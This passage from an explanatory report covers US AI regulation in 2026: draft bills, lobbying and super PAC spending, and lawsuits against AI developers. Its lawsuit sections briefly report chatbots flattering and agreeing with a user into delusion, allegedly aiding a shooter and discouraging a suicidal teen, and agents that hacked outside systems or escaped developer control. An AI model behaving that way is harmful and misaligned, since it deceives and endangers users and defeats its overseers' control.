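He added that federal rules should serve mainly as a floor for the states. He admitted that the October draft's pre-emption clause had been too broad, and that his staff should not have presented the document as close to a finished bill. According to EconoTimes, he had not read the draft and said the team had gone beyond its task. In October, though, Anthropic had stood behind the text, saying in a statement in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework".

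A federal floor would almost completely answer the objection to pre-emption, because California could keep its reporting rules and add a shutdown power. Amodei's plan is also better than FRONTIER on this point, since FRONTIER sets a ceiling in the three areas it covers. FRONTIER also lacks the plan's required waiting period, for which Amodei suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days.

The five measures only partly answer the other objections. Evaluators with an employee's access would see far more than visiting auditors do, but Bullock worried about who decides that an evaluator is competent and independent. A power to block models could mean either the immediate orders in FRONTIER or the slow court procedure in the October draft. The measures also offer nothing new for victims, although Cimino had said that Anthropic wanted to preserve state liability law.

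Amodei said Anthropic would back state and federal bills that fit these principles, or try to amend them. Anthropic's October draft left out licensed evaluators and immediate emergency orders, so its position on those provisions will be better evidence of what it wants than another essay.

### The White House and the new Congress

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. Roll Call reports that Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models a few days before Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft. The autumn accord on outside auditors was also voluntary. In November Trump said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

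The administration has still restricted developers, as its export controls on Anthropic's models showed. FRONTIER would allow federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency procedure. Even a president who dislikes regulation might object to that limit on presidential power.

FRONTIER has made little progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no further action by early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses and has to be reintroduced.

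They will be starting in a Congress controlled by Democrats, who won both houses in November and take over in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas for the companies. Transformer, which published Hashim's criticism of the Anthropic draft, thinks strong legislation has become much more likely.

A new law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. His administration has wanted to override state AI laws since 2025, so Democrats may face the same bargain as Trahan did in June. They could pass minimum federal standards, but Trump might refuse to sign a law that lets California set stricter ones.

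## Lobbying disclosures and campaign spending

The public learned what Anthropic was asking Congress for in October 2026 only because its draft bill leaked to Politico. US law requires companies to disclose how much they spend on lobbying and on which subjects, but not what they want done about those subjects. Election spending is easier to interpret because a group that pays for campaign advertisements has to report which candidate it supports or opposes.

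### What a lobbying report leaves out

A company that employs federal lobbyists must file form LD-2 with Congress within 20 days of the end of each quarter. It reports its total lobbying costs to the nearest $10,000, chooses codes for the general subjects (such as TRD for trade) and describes the specific issues under each code, with bill numbers where practical. It also names its lobbyists and lists the chambers of Congress and the federal agencies they contacted.

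Lobbying disclosures leave much unanswered, as Anthropic's report for April to June 2026 shows. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* gives the total spending, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) describes what the company lobbied on and whom it contacted.

| Part of the report | What Anthropic disclosed | What remains unknown |
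|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1.97 million | How much went on each subject |
| Subjects | Export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among others | Whether Anthropic wanted stricter or looser rules |
| Contacts | Both chambers of Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department, among others | Which officials its lobbyists met, and what they asked for |

In a lobbying disclosure, even "export controls" could cover opposite requests. Anthropic has long wanted tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, but it had strong reason to want looser limits on its own models, because export controls took two of them offline for several weeks that year. Similarly, "AI safety standards" would accurately describe its lobbying whether it asked for government-licensed evaluators or self-certified ones.

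The same problem affects Sacks's claim that the companies want antitrust law suspended so they can form a cartel. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI laboratories were discussing antitrust in Washington in the third quarter of 2026. They might have been asking for permission to coordinate a slowdown, as Amodei's September essay suggested, or complaining about a larger competitor, and we can't tell which from a subject heading.

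Some of the most influential conversations never appear in these reports. An executive counts as a lobbyist only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time for the company in a quarter on lobbying, so OpenAI probably did not have to name Sam Altman in its reports for the meetings he held on Capitol Hill in June 2026. Testimony to a congressional committee does not count as a lobbying contact, so the disclosure rules did not cover Altman's 2023 proposal for an AI licence, the request that critics mention most often.

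In California's quarterly reports, companies must also list the state bills they lobbied on, but don't have to disclose which side they took. The legislature's bill analyses provide some of this information by listing supporters and opponents, as the analysis of SB 53 did.

### How much the companies spend

Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to Bloomberg figures reported in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $13.10 million, and Microsoft spent $9.36 million. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, spent $4.9 million, seven times its 2024 total.

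OpenAI and Anthropic started lobbying much later. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic spent $210,000 in 2023, its first year, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was spending that much every ten days. It spent $3.53 million in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025, while OpenAI spent $2.22 million. Anthropic also outspent Nvidia between April and June.

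Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress.

Spending rose again in the third quarter, when Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act and reacting to the break-ins. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the federal government watchdog POGO, puts the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the previous quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but The Next Web's figures for the three companies add up to only $4.4 million. One possible reason is that payments to outside lobbying firms appear in both the company's report and the firm's, so totals are comparable only if they treat these payments the same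 way.

Companies that warn more loudly of catastrophe do not spend more on lobbying. Meta opposed both California bills on frontier AI, and its leaders have been among the least worried about extinction, yet it spent more than seven times as much as Anthropic in 2025. Some of that money had little to do with AI. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reports that Meta's lobbyists worked on children's online safety as well as AI regulation and chip exports.

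Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, but their clients included opponents of the AI companies, such as the recording industry. A large total is therefore weak evidence of capture. Companies also spend more when they have more to gain or lose from a law.

### OpenAI's requests to the European Union

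Journalists occasionally find out what a company lobbied for. In June 2023 *Time* used freedom-of-information requests to obtain a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft. In the paper, OpenAI argued against a proposed amendment that would have classed AI systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", the company wrote of its best-known language model at the time, although it accepted that people could use the model in high-risk ways.

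The final Act left out the amendment and put general-purpose models in a separate chapter. OpenAI said that it had given its views at policymakers' request and that it supported the EU's aim of building AI safely.

OpenAI wrote the paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman signed the extinction statement. The company looked two-faced because *Time* published its story three weeks after he signed. OpenAI asked for weaker rules by calling its model fairly safe, the way companies in other industries usually do. The episode supports the fear that incumbents seek weak rules, but not the idea that they need warnings of catastrophe to get them.

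### How often news reports describe capture

A single leaked paper might be unusual, so it helps to look at many cases. The AI Accountability Lab tried to do this in its May 2026 study of capture, led by the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane. Her team randomly selected 25 articles from 100 that researchers had shared with one another because they seemed to describe industry influence.

The researchers found the other 75 stories more systematically. They searched Google News for AI policy around three international AI summits, in Britain, South Korea and France, and got 24,629 results. They kept only the 683 Reuters stories with relevant words in the title, judged 181 of these to be on topic, and sampled 75 spread across the three summits.

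Two researchers read each article separately and marked which of 27 mechanisms of capture it described. The mechanisms include lobbying, bribery, political donations, research sponsorship and officials moving into industry jobs. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. Deciding what counts as capture evidently takes a lot of judgement, even with shared definitions.

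Attempts to shape public debate and expert knowledge were the most common category. Evasion of the law came second, mainly through companies disregarding or misinterpreting antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour rules. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters sample, so the results depend heavily on how the team chose the articles.

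None of the 27 mechanisms concerns warnings of catastrophe. The closest are "hyping technologies" and "ethics washing", in which a company pretends to protect safety while doing little about it. Another mechanism, playing down risks, is nearly the opposite of warning about them. The team also found 11 recurring arguments that people used to justify industry influence, and extinction is not among them.

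Critics of the warnings should find this awkward. The first of the three summits, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, concentrated on catastrophic risks. If talk of extinction were a leading method of capture, articles from those months would be a good place to find it.

The study could still have missed the influence of catastrophe warnings. Its readers may have recorded some warnings as hype. They were also looking for arguments that excuse weak regulation, and an executive asking for licensing would not seem to be making one. Warnings could also influence which problems officials discuss without any journalist reporting it. Press reports show what journalists noticed or what somebody alleged, not whether a law changed as a result, and Birhane's team says its findings cannot link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes.

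### Leading the Future and Public First

Both sides of the dispute over AI regulation spent on the 2026 midterms through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs have to report which candidates they support or oppose, which makes their records more useful than lobbying reports for learning what their donors want.

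The best-known AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the legislators who push for them. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*).

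A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. The condition keeps Anthropic's money out of campaign advertisements, but the gift may have freed the nonprofit to spend other donations on them.

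Smaller groups also supported stricter rules. One, Tomorrow Together, backed candidates who wanted to regulate data centres as well as AI. Gage calls it and a similar group, Guardrails Alliance, "AI populists", and distinguishes them from groups mainly concerned with catastrophic risk.

Gage reports that by 6 November, the groups opposed to strict regulation had spent $27.9 million on the elections, while the safety and populist groups together had spent $44.4 million. Two weeks before the vote, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI had told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". That may be true of much of the lobbying, but his side had more money in the elections, some of it from the head of a leading AI company.

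Campaign records also have gaps. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. Routing money this way can make it hard to see who finally received it and what they did with it. A watchdog alleges that the practice breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment.

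### The contest over Alex Bores

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the combined figure lower, at $21.3 million, which is more than two-fifths of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

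Some of Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for his past job at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration authorities, rather than for his AI law. The group's strategists evidently doubted that New York Democrats would reject a candidate for wanting to regulate AI.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had defeated the legislator it most wanted to stop, which might discourage others from writing similar laws. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the group spent over $8 million and a supporter of AI regulation still won. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ...". Public First spent much more than Leading the Future, but its candidate still lost.

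### The November results

After the New York primary, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to closely contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on races its candidates were already likely to win.

Spending on safe seats makes a group look powerful. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains how this worked for Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies funded and the AI groups took as their model. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. It could still advertise a success rate of about 92%. A politician who believes such a figure may avoid offending the industry, even if the money changed few results.

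Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its largest sum on a competitive race, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The groups that favoured regulation did better, especially the populist ones. Tomorrow Together won all six races it entered, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks nevertheless call AI's influence on the congressional results unclear. In one poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more said the same of other issues, such as government corruption and the cost of living.

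Party also affected the results. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and in the closest races most of the Republicans supported by either AI network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. A Democratic wave would have helped opponents of the AI companies in some races even without any campaign spending.

Catastrophic warnings also deserve little credit. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, likewise emphasises anger about data centres. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centre construction, and only then mentioned automated jobs and the possibility that AI might "kill us all". These results fit the earlier experiments in which messages about jobs and children persuaded people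 much more than messages about extinction.

### Why industry money opposed the warnings

Some of the AI industry's richest investors spent millions, through Leading the Future, against a legislator who turned warnings of catastrophe into law. They apparently expected laws like the RAISE Act to hurt their interests, and they would have had little reason to spend the money if such warnings served the whole industry. This counts against the broadest version of the capture argument, in which all AI companies benefit from frightening the public.

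Critics can reply that AI companies have different interests. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm invests in many start-ups, which might suffer if every developer had to pay for audits. Anthropic already does much of what the safety laws require, so it could gain if competitors had to do the same. On this account, the warnings protect Anthropic in particular, and its chief executive's donation to Public First was a sensible business decision.

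The details of the laws weaken this reply. The RAISE Act's revenue threshold exempts most start-ups but not Anthropic. Such a law might still help Anthropic against another large company that had spent less on safety, but that advantage is narrower than the one Sacks describes, and the law would make the other company improve its precautions. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm has also invested in OpenAI, so its partners were not defending only small companies.

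Brockman's donation is harder to fit into Sacks's theory. Gage lists the belief that regulation entrenches incumbents among Leading the Future's principles. OpenAI is one of the incumbents that regulation would supposedly entrench, yet its president gave $25 million to the group, which wants to get rid of strict state laws. Brockman may have other political reasons, and the money was his family's, not the company's, but he was in a good position to know whether those laws would help OpenAI.

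The fear of weak rules fits Brockman better. A company's leaders can publicly warn about extinction, gain a reputation for responsibility, and then pay to defeat people who try to make the company's promises enforceable. Altman signed the extinction statement, and OpenAI asked California for stronger safeguards in August 2026, while Brockman's money was helping a group that wanted Congress to override state laws. This would look like hypocrisy if one person had done it all. OpenAI could answer that Brockman, its president, is free to disagree with company policy, or that it wants strong rules as long as they are national.

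But defenders of the warnings expected incumbents to fight the laws that the warnings inspired, so both views explain the spending against Bores. They differ over whether the warnings made it easier or harder for the donors to get weak rules. In this contest, the warnings seem to have made it harder. The donors targeted Bores because he had written a law about catastrophic risk, and legislators who accepted the warnings supported that law.

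Leading the Future mainly wants a national law that overrides state ones, and it could still get one by accepting some federal duties on catastrophic risk in return. If its donors endorsed that bargain after opposing state laws for more than a year, critics would have much better evidence that warnings of catastrophe had helped the industry. The network had just over $20 million left after the election, enough to keep campaigning when the new Congress considers such a law.

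## Lawsuits and enforcement actions against developers

People who sue AI developers rely on existing laws, most of them much older than ChatGPT. By late 2026, at least ten states had sued OpenAI, as had the families of several people who died after long exchanges with its chatbot. Most of these cases concern present harms such as suicide, violence and the collection of children's data. In a few of the newest cases, the plaintiffs ask judges to stop companies from building more powerful models, and quote the companies' own warnings of catastrophe.

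### What a plaintiff has to prove

In April 2025 Phoenix Ikner, a student at Florida State University, killed two people on campus and injured six. He had been consulting ChatGPT. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026, in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*.

To win a negligence claim, she would have to show that OpenAI had a duty to take reasonable care to protect people like her husband, that it failed to do so, and that this failure caused his death even though somebody else chose to fire the gun.

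Both duty and causation depend on what OpenAI could have foreseen. In a 1992 case about a worker injured by an underground electric cable, Florida's Supreme Court explained that a company has a duty of care if its conduct creates a foreseeable risk of a general kind, but that causation requires a closer link to the injury that happened. An executive's warning that people might use AI to kill could therefore help establish a duty, but would do little to connect ChatGPT with a particular shooting.

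OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow's best reply is Ikner's chats with ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), from a separate suit, summarises her allegations about them, including that ChatGPT discussed how many deaths would bring a shooting national attention and told Ikner when the student union was busiest. OpenAI may answer that no employee saw those replies. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has also had to argue that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company.

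A plaintiff also needs standing, which usually means having suffered some harm personally. A widow suing over her spouse's death clearly meets this requirement. Standing is much harder to show for the risk of human extinction, which threatens everyone equally and hasn't happened. State attorneys general mostly avoid this problem because consumer protection statutes let them sue on the public's behalf.

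Courts normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court that a lawyer offers to prove the truth of its contents. But lawyers can use a party's own statements against it, so Anthropic could not keep out one of Amodei's essays merely by calling it hearsay. Lawyers can also use a statement, true or not, to show what a company knew.

Older warnings are less useful as evidence against the companies. Altman made some of his most quoted remarks early in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and Musk made his long before SpaceX built AI models. Those remarks are evidence of what the two men believed, but the companies can object that the men were not speaking for them.

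### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Two of them, Public Citizen and Heat Initiative, mostly work on consumer protection and children's safety online. Another, the Alliance for Secure AI, had opposed the pre-emption clause in the draft Great American AI Act.

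In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the nonprofits' lawyers start with the summer's break-ins and then quote the industry's leaders:

- Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and that there would be great companies in the meantime.
- Amodei said in 2025 that there was about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly".
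- Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon".
- Google DeepMind researchers wrote that artificial general intelligence could cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity".
- Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, mentioned the need to make sure that humanity keeps control of superintelligence.

They also cite the registration statement for Anthropic's share sale, which the company had amended two days earlier. In it, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more damage than the entire insurance industry could cover.

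Merchant and Seymour treat such statements as advertising. The nonprofits take them literally, writing "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It works partly by borrowing from other laws, so a company that breaks one of them in the course of business can also violate this one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful:

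1. letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
2. developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The fourth practice is the easiest to connect with an existing law, because hacking is a crime, although the companies can say that nobody intended the hacking. No statute forbids building a superintelligence. To cover the other practices, the nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which means unreasonably interfering with the public's health or its use of property.

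California courts have applied nuisance law to a dangerous product before. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld a ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, and they later settled for $305 million. The local governments that sued had to prove that the companies knew about the danger when they promoted the paint. If a judge requires similar proof from the nonprofits, the executives' warnings could be among their most useful evidence. One difference is that the paint was already on people's walls, while most of the harm the nonprofits fear has not happened yet.

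Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the advocacy groups want a court to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. That would be the third step of the accountability scale, the power to stop a model, exercised by a judge instead of a regulator. The Unfair Competition Law does not let private plaintiffs collect damages, so even a complete victory would not compensate anyone.

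The nonprofits may lack standing, because private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property. Swenson reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of argument in 2023, in a doctors' association's suit against the insurer Aetna. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument under federal rules a year later, so the nonprofits have good reason to prefer a state court.

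A judge might also decline to decide the case. California courts can refuse to issue an order under the Unfair Competition Law if doing so would require them to settle complicated questions of economic policy. Whether to halt work at five of the most important companies in the American economy looks like such a question. The plaintiffs can reply that judges have to act because legislators have not, but that may not persuade a judge who doubts that a court could supervise a freeze on AI research.

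Even if the judge accepts Amodei's 25% figure, it does not show how much a freeze would reduce the risk. His estimate covers AI in general, including systems built by companies the nonprofits have not sued. Stopping five American developers might lower the risk, or it might mainly help their Chinese competitors.

The companies could also argue that by requiring frontier developers to publish certain safety documents, SB 53 implies that developing frontier models is lawful. This defence would matter a great deal to critics of weak laws. California courts let another statute block an unfair competition claim only if that statute bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. SB 53 does neither, so the defence looks weak.

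Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). Bot Mutiny found no ruling by the following day.

### Families' suits over chatbots

Megan Garcia brought the first widely followed case about a chatbot and a suicide in October 2024, when she sued Character Technologies. Her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after forming an intense attachment to one of the company's chatbots. She also sued Google, which had employed the company's founders and later licensed its technology.

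In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech, and she let Garcia pursue claims that the app was a defectively designed product. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, on undisclosed terms. The settlement left the main legal questions for other courts to decide.

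Garcia alleged that Google's own research had found the technology too dangerous to release. This much narrower warning meant she did not need to cite an executive's prediction of human extinction.

Adam Raine's parents likewise rely mainly on what ChatGPT told their son and how OpenAI designed it. Florida's complaint quotes their allegations at length. When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign that might lead someone to stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to. OpenAI denies responsibility. In November 2025, it argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to seek help.

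More families have sued. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that brings cases against technology companies, announced a suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old with no history of mental health problems. It announced two other suits the same day, concerning adults who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. The claims include product liability, negligence and wrongful death. A San Francisco court is handling many such cases together, so families don't have to fight separately over the same company documents.

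People who worry about catastrophe have sometimes helped in disputes like these by producing evidence about present harms. One small example involves Allan Brooks, whose case Florida's complaint describes. ChatGPT convinced him over several weeks that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who has said publicly that the pace of AI development terrifies him, examined the chats and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

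### State suits that cite both kinds of harm

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026), the state argues in its 83-page complaint that OpenAI should have known what damage ChatGPT would do. Most of the complaint contrasts the company's marketing with accounts of suicides, shootings, bad medical advice and children's dependence on chatbots. The Florida Attorney General is also conducting a criminal investigation that followed the university shooting.

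In its allegations about Altman's character, the complaint quotes a 2015 blog post in which he imagined a superhuman machine that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes out humanity while pursuing some other goal. Florida's lawyers cite the post to argue that he recruited scientists with promises of a utopia while knowing that the project might end in extinction. Altman wrote the post before OpenAI was founded, but it is his own statement, and the state is suing him personally.

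The warning is only a small part of a complaint about present harms. Even without it, Florida could argue that OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT's safety. But its inclusion is direct evidence that plaintiffs use warnings of catastrophe in such cases, as defenders of the warnings would predict.

The warnings became more important in September, when Florida asked a state judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by an outside party. Florida made the request after a federal judge sent its lawsuit back to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. In June, the state had asked the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and from collecting children's data without parental consent, among other orders. None of the orders listed in EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*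 would halt development.

Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) reports that the state now also relied on extinction fears. According to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026), Florida's lawyers used the executives' calls for a slowdown against them, writing that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, challenged Altman to join the state's request if he had meant what he said.

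The September motion also covers ordinary uses of ChatGPT. Florida wants to bar minors from using the chatbot, stop it from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged, and restrict how human it sounds, including its use of the first person. Uthmeier evidently thought he could protect children from chatbots and the public from runaway agents at the same time.

OpenAI replied that it would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Walker and Lotz write that the company had recently announced its pause in training, so Florida's motion probably didn't cause it. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

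Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states filed separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints share large passages of text. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also cite agents that hacked outside systems, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of such agents.

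The eight states give several examples of false reassurance, including a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, which they say OpenAI did not keep. This is probably OpenAI's July 2023 promise to use a fifth of its computing power for work on controlling future superintelligent systems. If so, a promise motivated by fear of catastrophe has become evidence in cases mainly about suicide, violence and children's privacy.

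Tuoi Tre News reports that the eight states want financial penalties and want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values. OpenAI might never be able to prove this to a judge. California's suit of 16 November relies more on the incidents and on OpenAI's alleged breaches of its own policies.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, was investigating chatbots before the break-ins. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and protected children. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

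In 2026 the FTC opened a broader investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, reports that the agency demanded documents about safety incidents on 14 October. CBS News reported that the FTC had also asked about safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Its questions suggest that it was more worried about the break-ins than about anything Altman or Amodei had said about extinction.

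The FTC is using its long-standing power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on such practices. Instead, it often obtains a settlement in which the company accepts specific duties, including regular outside assessments, for as long as 20 years. Violating the settlement can then lead to large fines. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

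A similar order could give an AI developer binding duties that Congress has not imposed. It could cover both catastrophic and present harms, because promises about containing agents and about protecting teenagers can both be deceptive. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

### Money, duties and disclosures so far

The largest payment to date came from a copyright lawsuit unrelated to catastrophe. Authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated copies of their books. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training AI on books could be lawful, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated ones. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, and to destroy the pirated files. The court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. Some copyright holders wanted more, and Bloomberg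 Law's *‘Chicken Soup’ Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026) reports that one publisher left the settlement to bring its own case against Anthropic and seven other companies.

Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI as a nonprofit, sued it and accused its leaders of betraying that mission for profit. At the trial in May 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read aloud from his diary, including a passage about how making money "sounds great and all". Florida quoted the diary in its own complaint less than a month later. The trial did not restore OpenAI's original structure. In November, OpenAI still had a for-profit company, and Altman still ran OpenAI.

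| Case | Main legal theory | Use of catastrophic warnings | Stage | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits v. five developers | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Central | Filed November 2026 | No ruling reported |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | Deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance | Minor in June, prominent in September | Motion to halt new models pending in mid-November | No order reported |
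| Eight states v. OpenAI | False safety claims and misuse of children's data | Indirect, through escaped agents and self-improving models | Filed October 2026 | No ruling reported |
| California v. OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Relies more on incidents and company policies | Filed November 2026 | No ruling reported |
| *Raine* and similar suits | Product liability, negligence and wrongful death | Not central | Many grouped in one San Francisco proceeding | OpenAI added parental controls without a court order |
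| *Joshi* (university shooting) | OpenAI's responsibility for the gunman's use of ChatGPT | Not central | OpenAI has asked for dismissal | No ruling reported |
| *Garcia* | Product liability, negligence and wrongful death | Not central; cites narrower research at Google | Settled January 2026 | Terms undisclosed |
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | Betrayal of OpenAI's nonprofit mission | Background to the founding mission | Trial in spring 2026 | Diary made public; for-profit company remains |
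| Authors v. Anthropic | Copyright | None | Final approval July 2026 | $1.5 billion and destruction of pirated files |
| FTC inquiry | Unfair or deceptive practices | Mainly asks about incidents and safeguards | Investigation continuing | Companies must supply documents and testimony |

So far, the only known payment from these cases was for copying books, a present harm. The suits that rely on catastrophic warnings have not yet won money or a binding order, but they are much newer. Garcia waited about 15 months for a settlement, and the nonprofits filed their case only in November.

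The difference may also persist, because courts can assess damages for a pirated book much more easily than for a possible future disaster. If the warnings produce results in court, the most likely results are disclosures from company files or better evidence for an attorney general who already has a case about chatbots.

These plaintiffs mainly target the leading developers, and none is using a safety law to burden a small rival. Character Technologies, a smaller company, faced ordinary claims over a child's death. No developer has defeated an injured person's claim by citing compliance with SB 53 in any reported case. These facts count against both fears of capture, although SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and few courts have had a chance to consider such a defense.

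### Legal risk as a reason for silence

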